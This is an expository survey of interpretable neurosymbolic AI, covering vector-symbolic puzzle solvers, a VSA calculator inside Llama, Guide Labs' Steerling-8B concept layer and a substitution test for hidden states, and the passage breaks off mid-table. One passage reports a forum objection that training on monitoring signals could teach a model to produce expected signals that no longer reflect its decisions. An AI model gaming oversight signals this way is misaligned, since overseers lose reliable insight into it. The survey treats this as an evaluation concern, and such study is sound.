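NVSA solved 87.7% of the puzzles in RAVEN and 88.1% of those in I-RAVEN, both records at the time. In RAVEN, each wrong candidate answer differs from the right one in a single attribute, so a network can find the answer without using the puzzle by picking the most common attribute values among the candidates. I-RAVEN removes this shortcut, and most of the deep-learning systems that Hersche and colleagues list scored below 50% on it. NVSA cannot use the shortcut because it predicts the missing panel before it compares the candidates.

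The vector algebra also made reasoning much faster. Nine positions can hold shapes in 511 different ways, which gives the distribute-three rule more than 260 million possible versions. An earlier system, PrAE, searches only some of these possibilities and took 648 minutes to solve 2,000 puzzles with a 3×3 arrangement of shapes in each panel. Hersche and colleagues removed its search restrictions, which improved its accuracy but increased the time to 15,408 minutes, or 10.7 days. NVSA took 63.2 minutes, making it 244 times faster than the unrestricted PrAE, and was 96.9% accurate, compared with 97.5% for the unrestricted PrAE.

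Both systems received the true attributes in this test. When NVSA had to work from images, it solved only 54.3% of I-RAVEN puzzles with this arrangement, according to the comparison in *Probabilistic Abduction for Visual Abstract Reasoning via Learning Rules in Vector-symbolic Architectures* (Hersche, di Stefano and colleagues, 2024). Most of the errors therefore seem to come from the image network, the only part of the system that nobody can interpret. When that network gets an attribute wrong, the auditor would find valid reasoning that starts from false premises.

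Binding may contribute to this weakness. A product vector resembles none of its factors, so training on large triangles and small squares does not help the network predict the target vector for a large square. With this encoding, the image network could not recognize combinations of attribute values that were missing from its training data. Adding the attribute vectors to the product raised accuracy on new combinations to as much as 72%. NVSA also needs a separately trained network for each of the seven layouts in the dataset.

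The concept names also may not match what the vectors represent. End-to-end training adjusts only the image network, using the right answer and the true rule for each puzzle. It includes no direct check that the vector for "triangle" responds to triangles. If the network learned the five shape types in reverse order, NVSA would still choose the right panels, because a rising progression would become a falling one. Only the rule labels could reveal the mistake, and only if they record the direction of the progression. Designers can avoid the problem by training the network on labelled shapes, which NVSA also allows.

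### Learning the rules

People wrote NVSA's rules by hand. Its successor, Learn-VRF, which Hersche and colleagues introduced in the 2024 paper, learns them from examples. Each rule must fit a template with six slots:

(c₁ * c₂ * c₃) ÷ (c₄ * c₅ * c₆)

Here * is binding, ÷ is unbinding, and each slot holds either the vector of a panel or a neutral vector that changes nothing. With fractional power encoding, binding adds values and unbinding subtracts them, so each rule amounts to one sum of three values minus another. The weight of each panel in each slot is learned during training. To read a rule, one takes the panel with the largest weight in each slot and simplifies. If x and y are the two known values in the last row, one learned rule was (y + x + x) − (0 + x + 0), which simplifies to x + y, the addition rule. Another simplified to x plus the first value in the top row minus the second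 value in that row, which covers both the constant rule and one version of distribute three.

Learn-VRF solved 84.1% of I-RAVEN puzzles when given the true attributes as input. It also scored between 98.8% and 100% on pairings of rules and attributes that were absent from its training data, such as a progression in size, while a conventional network scored between 15% and 75%.

However, the formulas describe the model's reasoning only approximately. Reading off the largest weight in each slot discards the others. The 84.1% score also comes from a variant that blends the predictions of all its rules, while a variant that picks one rule scored 81.3%. Learn-VRF learns separate formulas for each row, so the formulas that test a rule on the first two rows may express a different rule from the formula that fills in the third.

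*Towards Learning Abductive Reasoning using VSA Distributed Representations* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2024) removes this last problem. Its system, ARLC, uses one set of formulas for all rows and extends the template to twelve slots. ARLC has 480 trainable parameters and solved 92.4% of I-RAVEN puzzles, again with the true attributes as input.

Formulas this simple can be checked by hand. One of the examples in the ARLC paper has these values:

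| | First panel | Second panel | Third panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Row 2 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Row 3 | 3 | 2 | ? |

Addition fits both complete rows and predicts 5 for the last one. Learn-VRF's formula for distribute three adds up another complete row and subtracts the two known values. It also fits both complete rows, giving 9 for each, but predicts 13 for the last one, so the two rules tie. Camposampiero and colleagues propose to break the tie with an extra term, the sum of a row minus the sum of the first column, which is always zero under distribute three. But the term is also zero here, because the first column and each complete row add up to 18, so the tie remains. The second column adds up to 5 and would have worked. This flaw can be found with hand arithmetic, which is true of few errors in an ordinary network's weights.

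ARLC cannot learn some of the rules for position, such as one that puts a shape in the third panel wherever the first or second panel has one. It fails because the rule concerns individual shapes, while ARLC's template treats each panel as a single value. *Systematic Abductive Reasoning via Diverse Relation Representations in Vector-symbolic Architecture* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds vectors for true and false, vectors that repeat after a fixed number of steps, and a second template for logical rules. These additions cover the missing cases, but the designers chose them knowing which rules generate the puzzles.

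### Comparisons with language models

Hersche, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Learning to Reason*, compared ARLC with two language models, GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B. They also made a harder test, I-RAVEN-X, which has ten panels per row instead of three and attribute values of up to 1,000. All the systems received the true attributes, the language models as lists of numbers. This table gives the percentage of correct values on arithmetic rules:

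| System | I-RAVEN | I-RAVEN-X, range 50 | I-RAVEN-X, range 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.6 | 30.4 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | 45.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| ARLC, learned rules | 99.9 | 81.6 | 61.6 |
| ARLC, programmed rules | 100 | 99.8 | 99.5 |

Extending ARLC's range from 50 to 1,000 required a larger codebook but no retraining. The version with rules programmed by people stayed almost exact, but the version with learned rules lost more than a third of its accuracy, presumably because small errors in the weights matter more with longer sums and larger numbers.

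The language models' results are poor evidence about the models of late 2026. The researchers ran the tests between July and October 2024, used a GPT-4 version from June 2023, and told the models to return only the missing numbers, so the models could not write out their working.

In a signed review of *Towards Learning to Reason*, David Tena Cucala raises two objections that also apply to newer models. The first is that solving a Raven's matrix includes working out which attributes matter, and a list of attribute values does that part for the solver. He also asks why the paper leaves out inductive logic programming, an older family of methods that search for logical rules that fit a set of examples. These methods produce readable rules without vectors. The paper's comparison therefore cannot show that concept vectors are what makes ARLC's reasoning accurate or readable.

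### A symbolic calculator inside a language model

Varun Dhanraj and Chris Eliasmith at the University of Waterloo have put a VSA inside an existing language model. Their preprint, *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs via Neurosymbolic Representations* (2025), uses Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and internal states of 4,096 numbers. The model reads a question such as "What is 932 times 152 mod 1000?", and the system then does the following:

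1. It takes the model's state at the last token, just before layer 17.
2. A linear encoder turns this state into a VSA vector that holds the digits of both numbers and the type of problem.
3. The system unbinds the digits and the problem type, and an ordinary Python function computes the answer.
4. A linear decoder turns the VSA vector for the answer into a state of 4,096 numbers.
5. The system averages this with the original state, and the model continues from there.

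Researchers train the encoder on questions with known numbers and problem types. They train the decoder further until the model outputs the right answer, because the later layers normally receive a state that contains the question rather than its solution.

Dhanraj and Eliasmith compared their hybrid with the plain model, with chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to write out its steps) and with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. They trained on eight problem types and held back addition and integer division. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

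| Problem | Hybrid | Plain model | Chain of thought | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder (x mod y) | 98.0 | 57.0 | 74.0 | 18.3 |
| Multiplication, last three digits | 97.5 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 2.3 |
| Greatest common divisor | 94.4 | 62.8 | 94.0 | 89.8 |
| x² mod y | 65.3 | 3.0 | 22.0 | 3.0 |
| Bitwise XOR | 97.3 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Mean of the eight trained types | 90.0 | 17.6 | 28.0 | 17.8 |
| Addition (not trained) | 99.7 | 100 | 77.0 | 1.0 |
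| Integer division (not trained) | 98.1 | 99.0 | 94.0 | 51.0 |

The preprint's main claim is that the hybrid solved 24.5 times more problems than chain of thought and LoRA. The published version, *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations* (2025), reports 15.4 times more. The preprint's figure is an average of the ratios for each task, so it includes a ratio of almost 100 for bitwise XOR, where chain of thought got 1% right. The hybrid's mean accuracy is about three times that of chain of thought and five times that of LoRA.

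The hybrid did the hard part of each problem in Python, while neither baseline had a calculator. A fairer baseline would be a model that passes the numbers as text to the same Python functions. Without that comparison, the results show that the hybrid can read numbers from the model's state and write an answer back into it, but not that this works better than ordinary tool use.

The hybrid's readings also add little to linear probing, because the encoder, unbinding and comparison with a codebook vector are all linear. The score for "the hundreds digit of the second number is 9" is therefore the dot product of the model's state with one fixed vector. The VSA organizes many such probes conveniently but does not make them more powerful. Dhanraj argues in the thesis that a linear map cannot create information, so the model's state must already hold the two numbers and the operation in separable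 form. This is a fair argument that they can be decoded, but how the model itself would have used the numbers remains unknown, because the Python function takes over the calculation.

The record of the calculation can still differ from the model's output. At layer 17, the encoder misreads 1.5% of hundreds digits, 2.0% of tens and 1.0% of ones. Each question has two numbers, so the encoder should get all six digits right at least 91% of the time. But the hybrid answered only 65.3% of the x² mod y questions correctly. Unless the encoder reads these questions much worse than average, the hybrid got about a quarter of them wrong after Python had computed the right answer. An auditor checking the VSA vector for those questions would see the right answer, even though the model gave the user a wrong one. Dhanraj and Eliasmith suggest that a single decoder may be too crude for problems where the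 model's own calculation is complicated, and that several decoders at different layers might work better.

### Questions the designers did not plan for

The hybrid is designed not to intervene on unfamiliar problems. It compares the problem type it decodes with the eight in its codebook and intervenes only if the best similarity is at least 0.8. One remainder question scored 1.03 for "modulo", and an integer division question scored 0.57. Without intervening, the hybrid did about as well as the plain model on addition and division, while LoRA training ruined the model's addition. Dhanraj also reports that none of the non-mathematical questions in a separate test passed the threshold. The threshold protects the model's other abilities, but the system doesn't show how the model handles questions that fall below it.

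Dhanraj and Eliasmith suggest that the score of 0.57 reflects some similarity between the model's methods for division and for remainders. The evidence for this is weak, because the encoder never trained on division questions and the score could reflect anything the two kinds of question have in common, including their subject.

The linear encoder's accuracy also depends on the question's phrasing. *Scalable Neurosymbolic LLM Reasoning via Multi-Token Encoding* (Dhanraj and Eliasmith, 2026) varies the format of its arithmetic questions and replaces the linear encoder with a small transformer that reads the states at several tokens. Average accuracy was 93.1% with the new encoder and 53.6% with the linear one. The new encoder also performed much better on longer inputs in experiments with four- and six-digit numbers.

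The transformer encoder is more accurate than the linear one, but it makes the system weaker evidence about the language model. Dhanraj's argument that the encoder only rearranges what the state already separates no longer applies, because a transformer can do substantial computation itself. In the thesis, the linear encoder did best around layers 17 to 19, where it misread about 0.5 digits out of three. The transformer encoder did best at layers 1 and 2, where it misread about 0.05. The language model has done little processing by those layers, so the transformer encoder may mostly be parsing the question itself.

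Dhanraj extends the method beyond arithmetic in three further experiments. In one, a text-only language model answers questions about pictures with 92% accuracy. A separate segmentation model finds the objects, other pretrained networks turn the objects' outlines and labels into vectors, and the language model queries the resulting VSA. In another, a VSA describes a simple grid world that the model has to navigate. In the third, a VSA stores the model's previous guesses in a number game. In all three, the VSA holds information that other software has prepared for the language model, and the model's own reasoning about that information remains as hard to read as before.

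None of these systems has handled open-ended language. RAVEN needs five attributes and four kinds of rule, and the Waterloo hybrid needs ten digits and eight Python functions. No one has a complete list of the concepts relevant to a question such as whether a contract is fair, let alone a function that computes the answer from them.

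## Language models trained with a layer of named concepts

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, has tried to create a list of named concepts for open-ended text. It compiled more than 33,000 concepts from training text and trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to express its predictions in terms of them. Nearly all the evidence about the model comes from the company, mainly from a technical report by its staff, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026).

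### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Steerling-8B adapts the *concept bottleneck*, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. One network turns the input x into scores c for named concepts, and another turns those scores into a prediction y:

x → c → y

A model that grades knee X-rays for arthritis, for example, might score "bone spurs" and "narrowed joint space" and then compute the grade from these scores alone. During training, a concept loss penalizes scores that differ from the concept labels, and a prediction loss penalizes wrong grades. A radiologist who sees that the score for bone spurs is wrong can correct it and have the model recompute the grade.

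This only works if each score measures the concept it is named after. Scores can also carry other information, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose a bottleneck has a single concept, "has fur", and the model must tell cats from dogs. Every animal in the data has fur, so the correct score is always 1 and the model can only guess, with a prediction loss of 0.69. But suppose the first network gives cats 0.9 and dogs 0.8, and the second computes 20 × (score − 0.85), which is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The concept loss then averages 0.16 and the prediction loss is 0.31. The total of 0.48 is lower than 0.69, so training on the sum of the two losses favours the leaky scores.

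Someone reading these scores would conclude only that the model predicts both animals have fur. Correcting a dog's score from 0.8 to 1 would raise the output to +3, and the model would classify the dog as a cat with high confidence.

Researchers can measure leakage by comparing a predictor's accuracy when it uses the model's scores with its accuracy when it uses the true concept labels. In this example, the predictor is 50% accurate with the true labels and 100% accurate with the scores, so the scores must contain information that the labels don't. Scores can also leak information unrelated to the model's task. To test whether the X-ray scores reveal a patient's sex, a researcher could train one probe to predict sex from the scores and another to predict it from the true labels, then compare their accuracy.

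Koh and colleagues could prevent leakage by training the two networks separately and giving the second only true labels, but the second network is then never trained on the imperfect scores it will receive in use. Another remedy is to provide a separate channel for the extra information. Aya Abdelsalam Ismail, later a co-founder of Guide Labs, and colleagues did this for generative models in 2024 by adding unnamed concepts and penalizing their overlap with the named ones. Steerling-8B combines both remedies.

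Earlier language models with readable layers had far fewer named concepts, or none. Chung-En Sun and colleagues used ChatGPT to define concepts for particular tasks, such as sorting news into world, sport, business and technology. John Hewitt and colleagues' Backpack models gave each word several unnamed sense vectors that people could inspect.

### Where the names come from

Guide Labs' annotation system, Atlas, cuts 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of about 150 to 256 tokens. An existing language model, Mistral Small, writes 10 to 15 tags for each chunk, such as "fishing techniques" or "informational guide", producing about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct. Atlas groups the distinct tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters, discards about 17,000 incoherent ones, has Mistral name and describe the rest, and then merges near-duplicates. A smaller network learns from the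 results to label any text, and Guide Labs used it to annotate 11 billion chunks.

Of the 33,732 labels in the final vocabulary, about 33,600 describe content, 80 describe tone, 38 describe references to demographic groups, and 8 are relevant to alignment. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts mostly describe what a passage is about. An auditor could learn from a label such as "tenant-landlord legal relations" that the model is drawing on housing law, but not whether it has checked that a notice period has expired. The vocabulary would therefore be a poor record of many kinds of reasoning even if every score were accurate.

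The labels are also noisy. A language model rated their relevance to their chunks from 1 to 5. The original tags averaged 3.62 and the concepts derived from them 3.50, but the smaller network's labels for new text averaged only 2.94. Steerling-8B was trained on the smaller network's labels. These labels only mark concepts as present, so a missing label does not mean that a concept is absent.

### Splitting a prediction into concepts

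Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 masked positions and fills them in any order, instead of writing one token after another. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

The transformer has 32 layers and states of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, one small network reads the state h and gives each *known* concept, meaning each label in the Atlas vocabulary, a score between 0 and 1. Another scores 101,196 *unknown* concepts, which the model develops during training without labels. Each concept has its own vector. The concept layer multiplies every vector by its score and forms the sum

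h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

where k̂ is the total for the known concepts, û is the total for the unknown ones, and ε is the *residual*, h − k̂ − û. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at each position.

The model then scores every possible output token by taking the dot product of h̄ with that token's output vector. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so each concept makes a separate contribution to the score. In this two-dimensional example, the output vector for "lease" is (1, 0.5):

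| Part | Vector | Contribution to "lease" |
|---|---|---|
| Known: tenant-landlord law, 0.9 × (2, 0) | 1.8, 0 | 1.8 |
| Unknown concept, 0.7 × (1, 2) | 0.7, 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Residual | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Total | 3, 2 | 4.0 |

If an engineer sets the score for tenant-landlord law to zero and leaves the other parts alone, the score for "lease" falls by exactly 1.8.

Four losses shape the layer during training:

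- The *language modelling loss* rewards correct guesses for the masked tokens.
- The *concept loss* compares the known scores with the Atlas labels. A label applies to a whole chunk, so the loss uses the probability that the concept appears at least once in it. If two tokens have scores of 0.5 and 0.2 and the others have 0, this probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.
- The *reconstruction loss* trains the unknown concepts to reproduce whatever remains of h after subtracting the correctly labelled known concepts.
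- The *independence loss* penalizes correlation between the known and unknown parts.

To limit leakage, Guide Labs also replaces the known scores with the true labels all the time at first, half the time later in pretraining, and not at all by the end of a 150-billion-token follow-up run. In a test on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, ending the replacements during pretraining left capability unchanged but made the concepts match their names less well. A language model rated how well each concept's name matched the words its vector favours most. The average rating was about 2.6 out of 5 when the replacements ended early and 3.7 when they continued.

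The separation between known and unknown concepts also weakened after Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions. The independence loss rose from 1.55 after the follow-up run to 2.86 after this training. Madsen and colleagues have not established the cause, but they suggest that concepts may behave differently in a dialogue, where the user's text and the model's answer can have different subjects.

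### What the split does and does not establish

The split is exact because the residual contains whatever the concepts leave out. Madsen and colleagues note that h̄ is therefore identical to h. If someone replaced all the concept scores with random numbers and recalculated the residual, the residual would cancel the change and the model's output would stay the same. One could split the final state of any language model in the same way, using any list of vectors, so an exact split is not evidence that the named concepts affect the model's output.

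*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier design with no residual, in which the output layer received information only through the concepts. Guide Labs later tested the 1.5-billion-parameter model with and without a residual. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, its accuracy was about 31% without the residual and 36% with it. Guide Labs kept the residual but randomly removes parts of it during training so that the output layer learns to rely on the concepts.

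There is some evidence that this worked. Guide Labs' announcement of the model, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual after training had only a small effect on several benchmark tasks. This is much better evidence than the exact split, because it shows that the concepts together preserve most of what the output layer needs for those tasks.

Guide Labs also calculates the share of each output score that comes from concepts, using the absolute value of each contribution. In the "lease" example, the share is (1.8 + 1.4)/4.0, or 80%. Steerling-8B's share was 85.1% after pretraining, 87.6% after the follow-up run and 89.3% after instruction training.

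These percentages combine known and unknown concepts. In the example, the named concept accounts for only 45%, and a model could reach 89% with no contribution from named concepts. Ignoring signs can also make the residual seem less important than it is. If the known concepts contribute +10, the unknown ones −9 and the residual +1, the concepts' share is 95%, even though the residual supplies half of the final score of 2.

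Guide Labs names the unknown concepts only after training. Its paper *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes inferring what each one represents from the words its vector makes more likely. A layer of named concepts is supposed to make this kind of after-the-fact interpretation unnecessary. The unknown vectors also overlap heavily because Guide Labs, to save memory, builds all 101,196 of them from the same 256 directions. Many different combinations of scores would therefore give the same total, so the total for the unknown part is more trustworthy than the share assigned to any one unknown concept.

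### Scaling and the cost in capability

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the layer to test whether it limits the performance of larger models. The models had 9 million to 5.7 billion parameters, not counting the layer. Some were diffusion models and others predicted one token at a time. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that stays the same as models get larger.

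The experiments support this only in part. Madsen and colleagues say their experiments span three orders of magnitude of compute, but the compute they list for the concept models varies by a factor of only 31, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much as the largest of these. The vocabulary is also the same size in every model, so the layer accounts for about 89% of the smallest model's parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B's. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this burdens the small models and probably makes the improvement with scale look too steep.

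The researchers' best formula predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B on unseen text, close to the actual 2.72. This shows that losses for models with a concept layer are fairly predictable. Measuring how the layer affects loss at this size would require training a second 8-billion-parameter model on the same data without the layer.

The comparison with other developers' models cannot fill this gap. The table gives average scores in percent, on seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions:

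| Model | Base | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.4 | not listed |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues estimate that the other models used 2 to 16 times more compute than Steerling-8B, which scores about 6 points below their average as a base model and about 12 points below after instruction training. The difference in compute and mistakes unrelated to concepts presumably explain some of this. Late in pretraining, Guide Labs masked so much of the text that the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell to 29.8%. The follow-up run raised it to 46.4%. The other models date from 2023 to 2025, so the table is also weak evidence of how much a concept layer would reduce the performance of the far more capable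 models of late 2026.

Madsen and colleagues also claim, more surprisingly, that larger models become easier to interpret. They tracked how well the layer detects known concepts, how separate the known and unknown parts are, what share of the output comes from concepts, and how well the vectors match their names. All four measures improved with compute. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that detection and separation improve mainly with the number of parameters, and the match with names mainly with the amount of training text.

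The forecasts for separation were less reliable than the others. A formula based on compute alone predicted an independence loss of 2.16, so Steerling-8B's actual loss of 1.55 seemed better than expected. A formula that treats parameters and data separately fits the small models better, but it predicted 0.62, which makes 1.55 worse than expected.

The concept loss of 0.002 is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because it averages over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any one chunk. If each chunk has about eight labels, as in Atlas's held-out test, a predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same average probability would have a loss of about 0.0023. The February announcement gives a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. But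 AUC measures agreement with the labels, which may be wrong.

### Steering with the model's own concepts

Guide Labs steers the model by adding a concept's vector to the states of positions that are still masked, at a chosen transformer layer and every later one. Immediately after pretraining, roughly a third of the concepts, mainly rarer ones, never became active in the concept layer however strongly Guide Labs added their vectors. Steering should have worked for these concepts too if their vectors represented the same concepts in those transformer layers as in the concept layer.

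Mistral Small scored the steered texts from 0 to 2 for how strongly they expressed the concept and for writing quality. The harmonic mean in the last column is low if either score is low:

| Condition | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained model, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained model, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
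| After the follow-up run, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but it greatly reduced quality. Even after the follow-up run, steering only matched the overall result of prompting the weaker, pretrained model.

In the follow-up run, Guide Labs trained the model to respond to steering by adding concept vectors to its states and rewarding it for activating those concepts and favouring words typical of them. In a shorter run that isolated this training, the harmonic mean rose from 1.09 to 1.19, mostly because quality improved, and benchmark scores changed little. The result shows that a model can learn to respond to its concept vectors. It is weaker evidence that the vectors play the same part in the model's computation without steering, because Guide Labs trained the response directly.

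*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a larger test with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371. A Mistral model again scored the outputs. Mistral also named the concepts, so the labels and scores could reflect the same errors.

Removing a concept can affect words unrelated to it. When Guide Labs subtracted the vector for "academic and commercial publishing" from the output, words about publishing became less likely, but words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The output vectors for these unrelated words have negative dot products with the concept's vector, so subtracting it raised their scores. Guide Labs now lowers only the scores that the concept raises.

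Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applies these methods to safety. On a sample of harmful prompts, suppressing concepts or steering towards a refusal cut the rate of harmful answers from 80% to 29%. To steer towards a refusal, Guide Labs copies the whole pattern of concept scores from the sentence "I cannot help with that" onto the model's response to another prompt, which requires no understanding of what the individual concepts mean. The 29% is hard to judge without knowing how often the steered model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refused every request would give no harmful answers.

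### The claim of inherent interpretability

Soon after the release, simulus, a user of the forum LessWrong, raised a more basic objection in a comment headed *Steerling-8B* in *simulus shortform*. The user compared the design to a language model with a sparse autoencoder placed before its output layer, and argued that training the layer to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the named concepts had no effect on its decisions. The user likened this to what some safety researchers call "the most forbidden technique", training a model on the same signals that people use to monitor it. The danger is that the model learns to produce the expected signals, which then become less informative.

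Madsen and colleagues' technical report provides a reply of sorts. It calls a model inherently interpretable, for stated kinds of question and intervention, if it meets five conditions:

- *Nativeness*: the concept variables are part of the computation that produces the output.
- *Agreement*: the contributions predict how an intervention will change the output, within a stated tolerance.
- *Validity*: training prepared the model for interventions of that kind.
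- *Interpretation*: each description matches what its variable encodes.
- *Coverage*: the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the developer reports the remainder.

Steerling-8B only partly meets these conditions, which are stricter than a requirement to match labels. The concept scores do enter the sum that produces the output, but the residual cancels their effect unless someone holds it fixed or removes it. Agreement is exact when an engineer changes a score in the concept layer and looks only at the immediate effect on an output token. It is not exact when the engineer steers from an earlier layer, because the rest of the transformer responds non-linearly to the added vector. The early steering failures were failures of validity, which Guide Labs then addressed with training.

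Interpretation is the condition most relevant to the objection from LessWrong. Guide Labs' study with human raters tested the names in the Atlas library, not the vectors in the trained model. A language model rated how well the vectors' names matched the words they favoured, and the final version averaged 3.81 out of 5. This test could miss leakage. Madsen and colleagues themselves give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. Such a concept could still favour words about sport, and its contribution to the output would still be calculated correctly, but its name would mislead an auditor. A more direct test would probe the known scores for information that the labels do not contain.

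Meeting all five conditions would still leave most of the model's computation unexplained. The concept layer comes after all 32 layers of the transformer. When a user asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit, those layers interpret the lease, recall whatever law the model knows and combine the two before the concept layer receives the result. The concept layer might show that "tenant-landlord legal relations" raised the score of the word "no", but it would not show how the model reached that answer or whether it misread the lease. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit, saying their definition covers specified questions about the output, not every neuron in the model.

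Guide Labs can also trace a concept's score back to words in the prompt. Its method replaces a word's vector with the mask's vector, gradually changes it back to the word's own, and adds up the effects on the score along the way. The mask is a sensible starting point because the model learned from masked text. But the method also relies on the model's behaviour on blends of the two vectors, which it never encountered in training. Even an accurate result would show only which words in the lease affected the concept's score, not how the transformer processed them.

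## Replacing a trained network's internal states with symbolic formulas

Steerling-8B's transformer layers are as hard to interpret as any other language model's. McCoy and colleagues study ordinary layers like these, which have no codebook. They fit a formula that turns the input's words into a vector, replace the network's internal state with that vector, and check whether the network still performs its task. If it does, the formula must have supplied everything the rest of the network needed from that state.

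### The substitution test

The method, called DISCOVER, starts with a trained network and a record of its states on many inputs. The researchers split each input into fillers and roles, then fit the tensor product formula, W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) + b, by adjusting the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to minimize the squared difference between its output and the recorded states. They then take new inputs, feed the formula's vectors to the rest of the network, and count how often the network's whole output is correct.

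The simplest experiment uses a network that reverses lists of up to six letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. An encoder reads the letters one at a time and compresses the list into a single vector of 64 numbers, which a decoder uses to produce the reversed list. Both parts are gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older design that keeps one running state. All ten copies of the network reversed every test list correctly, so the 64 numbers must encode both the letters and their order.

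The letters are the obvious fillers, but the researchers have to guess the roles. McCoy and colleagues tried five schemes:

| Role scheme | Role of M in the list Q M Z C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | second | 6 |
| Right-to-left | third from last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | second from the left and third from the right | 21 |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | 1 |

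With bidirectional roles, the decoder was at least 99.98% accurate in all ten copies. Accuracy was nearly as high with right-to-left roles but low with left-to-right roles, which makes sense because the network has to output the last letter first.

The failure of left-to-right roles is useful, because it shows that the formula cannot fit just anything. With those roles, every choice of vectors implies that

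state(Q M Z) − state(Q S) + state(V S) = state(V M Z)

because the terms for Q and S cancel. Nothing forces a trained network to obey this equation.

McCoy and colleagues repeated the test on four network designs and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and interleaving letters from its two ends. With bidirectional roles, average accuracy was 97.3% for one of the twelve combinations and above 99% for the rest. Neighbour roles did worse every time, although they give the formula far more parameters. This may be partly because some different lists, such as AABAAA and AAABAA, have the same encoding under neighbour roles. But the two one-directional schemes each have six roles and a unique encoding for every list, and their accuracies still often differed widely, so the number of parameters cannot explain the results.

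The bag-of-words scheme failed on all three tasks. It worked much better on networks that McCoy and colleagues trained to sort letters into alphabetical order, a task where the original order does not matter. The test can therefore distinguish states that depend heavily on order from states that mostly do not.

A good fit shows that a set of roles is sufficient, but the network may not use all of them. Bidirectional roles, for example, include left-to-right positions, so they would also fit a network that used only those. Finding out which parts of the formula matter would require removing parts until it stopped working, which McCoy and colleagues have not done. Their formula also covers all the major vector-symbolic architectures as special cases, because W can compress the grid in the same ways those architectures do. A good fit is therefore evidence for binding in general but cannot show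 which kind a network uses.

### Sentences stored at the full stop

A language model has no single vector that obviously represents a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues chose the state at the full stop, the first position where the model has processed the whole sentence. They recorded this state at five depths in seven models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. To check that the state contains the sentence, they trained a separate *unpacking model* to write out the sentence from that one vector. They counted any output with a wrong word as a failure. The unpacking model reproduced every sentence of the form "The spy helped the poet", usually more than 85% of lists of three to five nouns, and usually more than half of a set of longer sentences with varied grammar.

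They then fed vectors from the formula to the unpacking model. With the roles subject, verb and object, the model again reproduced every simple sentence. For lists, vectors built with bidirectional roles worked about as well as the real states. Vectors built with roles based on the preceding word did much worse, even though there were 301 of those roles and only 12 bidirectional ones.

For the longer sentences, bidirectional roles surprisingly beat grammatical ones, even when the unpacking model's task was to output a grammatical analysis of the sentence. A researcher who had tried only grammatical roles might have concluded that the network's internal states have much less structure than they do.

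The unpacking model was also more accurate with the formula's vectors than with the real states it was trained on. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, its accuracy was 96% with the formula's vectors and 71% with the real states. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real states follow the formula imperfectly and that the formula gives a cleaned-up version of the same structure.

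That is plausible, but the formula also has the advantage of receiving the correct list of words and positions as input, so its vector can record them clearly even where the model's state has blurred or lost them. If a model confuses who hired whom because its state is unclear, an auditor needs to see that confusion, but the formula's vector would represent the sentence clearly.

### Six tasks in GPT-OSS-20b

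The unpacking model is a separate network, so these results do not show that the language models themselves use the structure. To test whether they do, McCoy and colleagues put the formula's vectors into GPT-OSS-20b while it answered questions. They fitted one formula for each task and each of 25 layers, then replaced the state of every input token whose state varies from question to question. The worked examples and instructions at the start of the prompt kept their original states.

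| Task | Example | Bidirectional roles | Task-specific roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | 94 | 185 |
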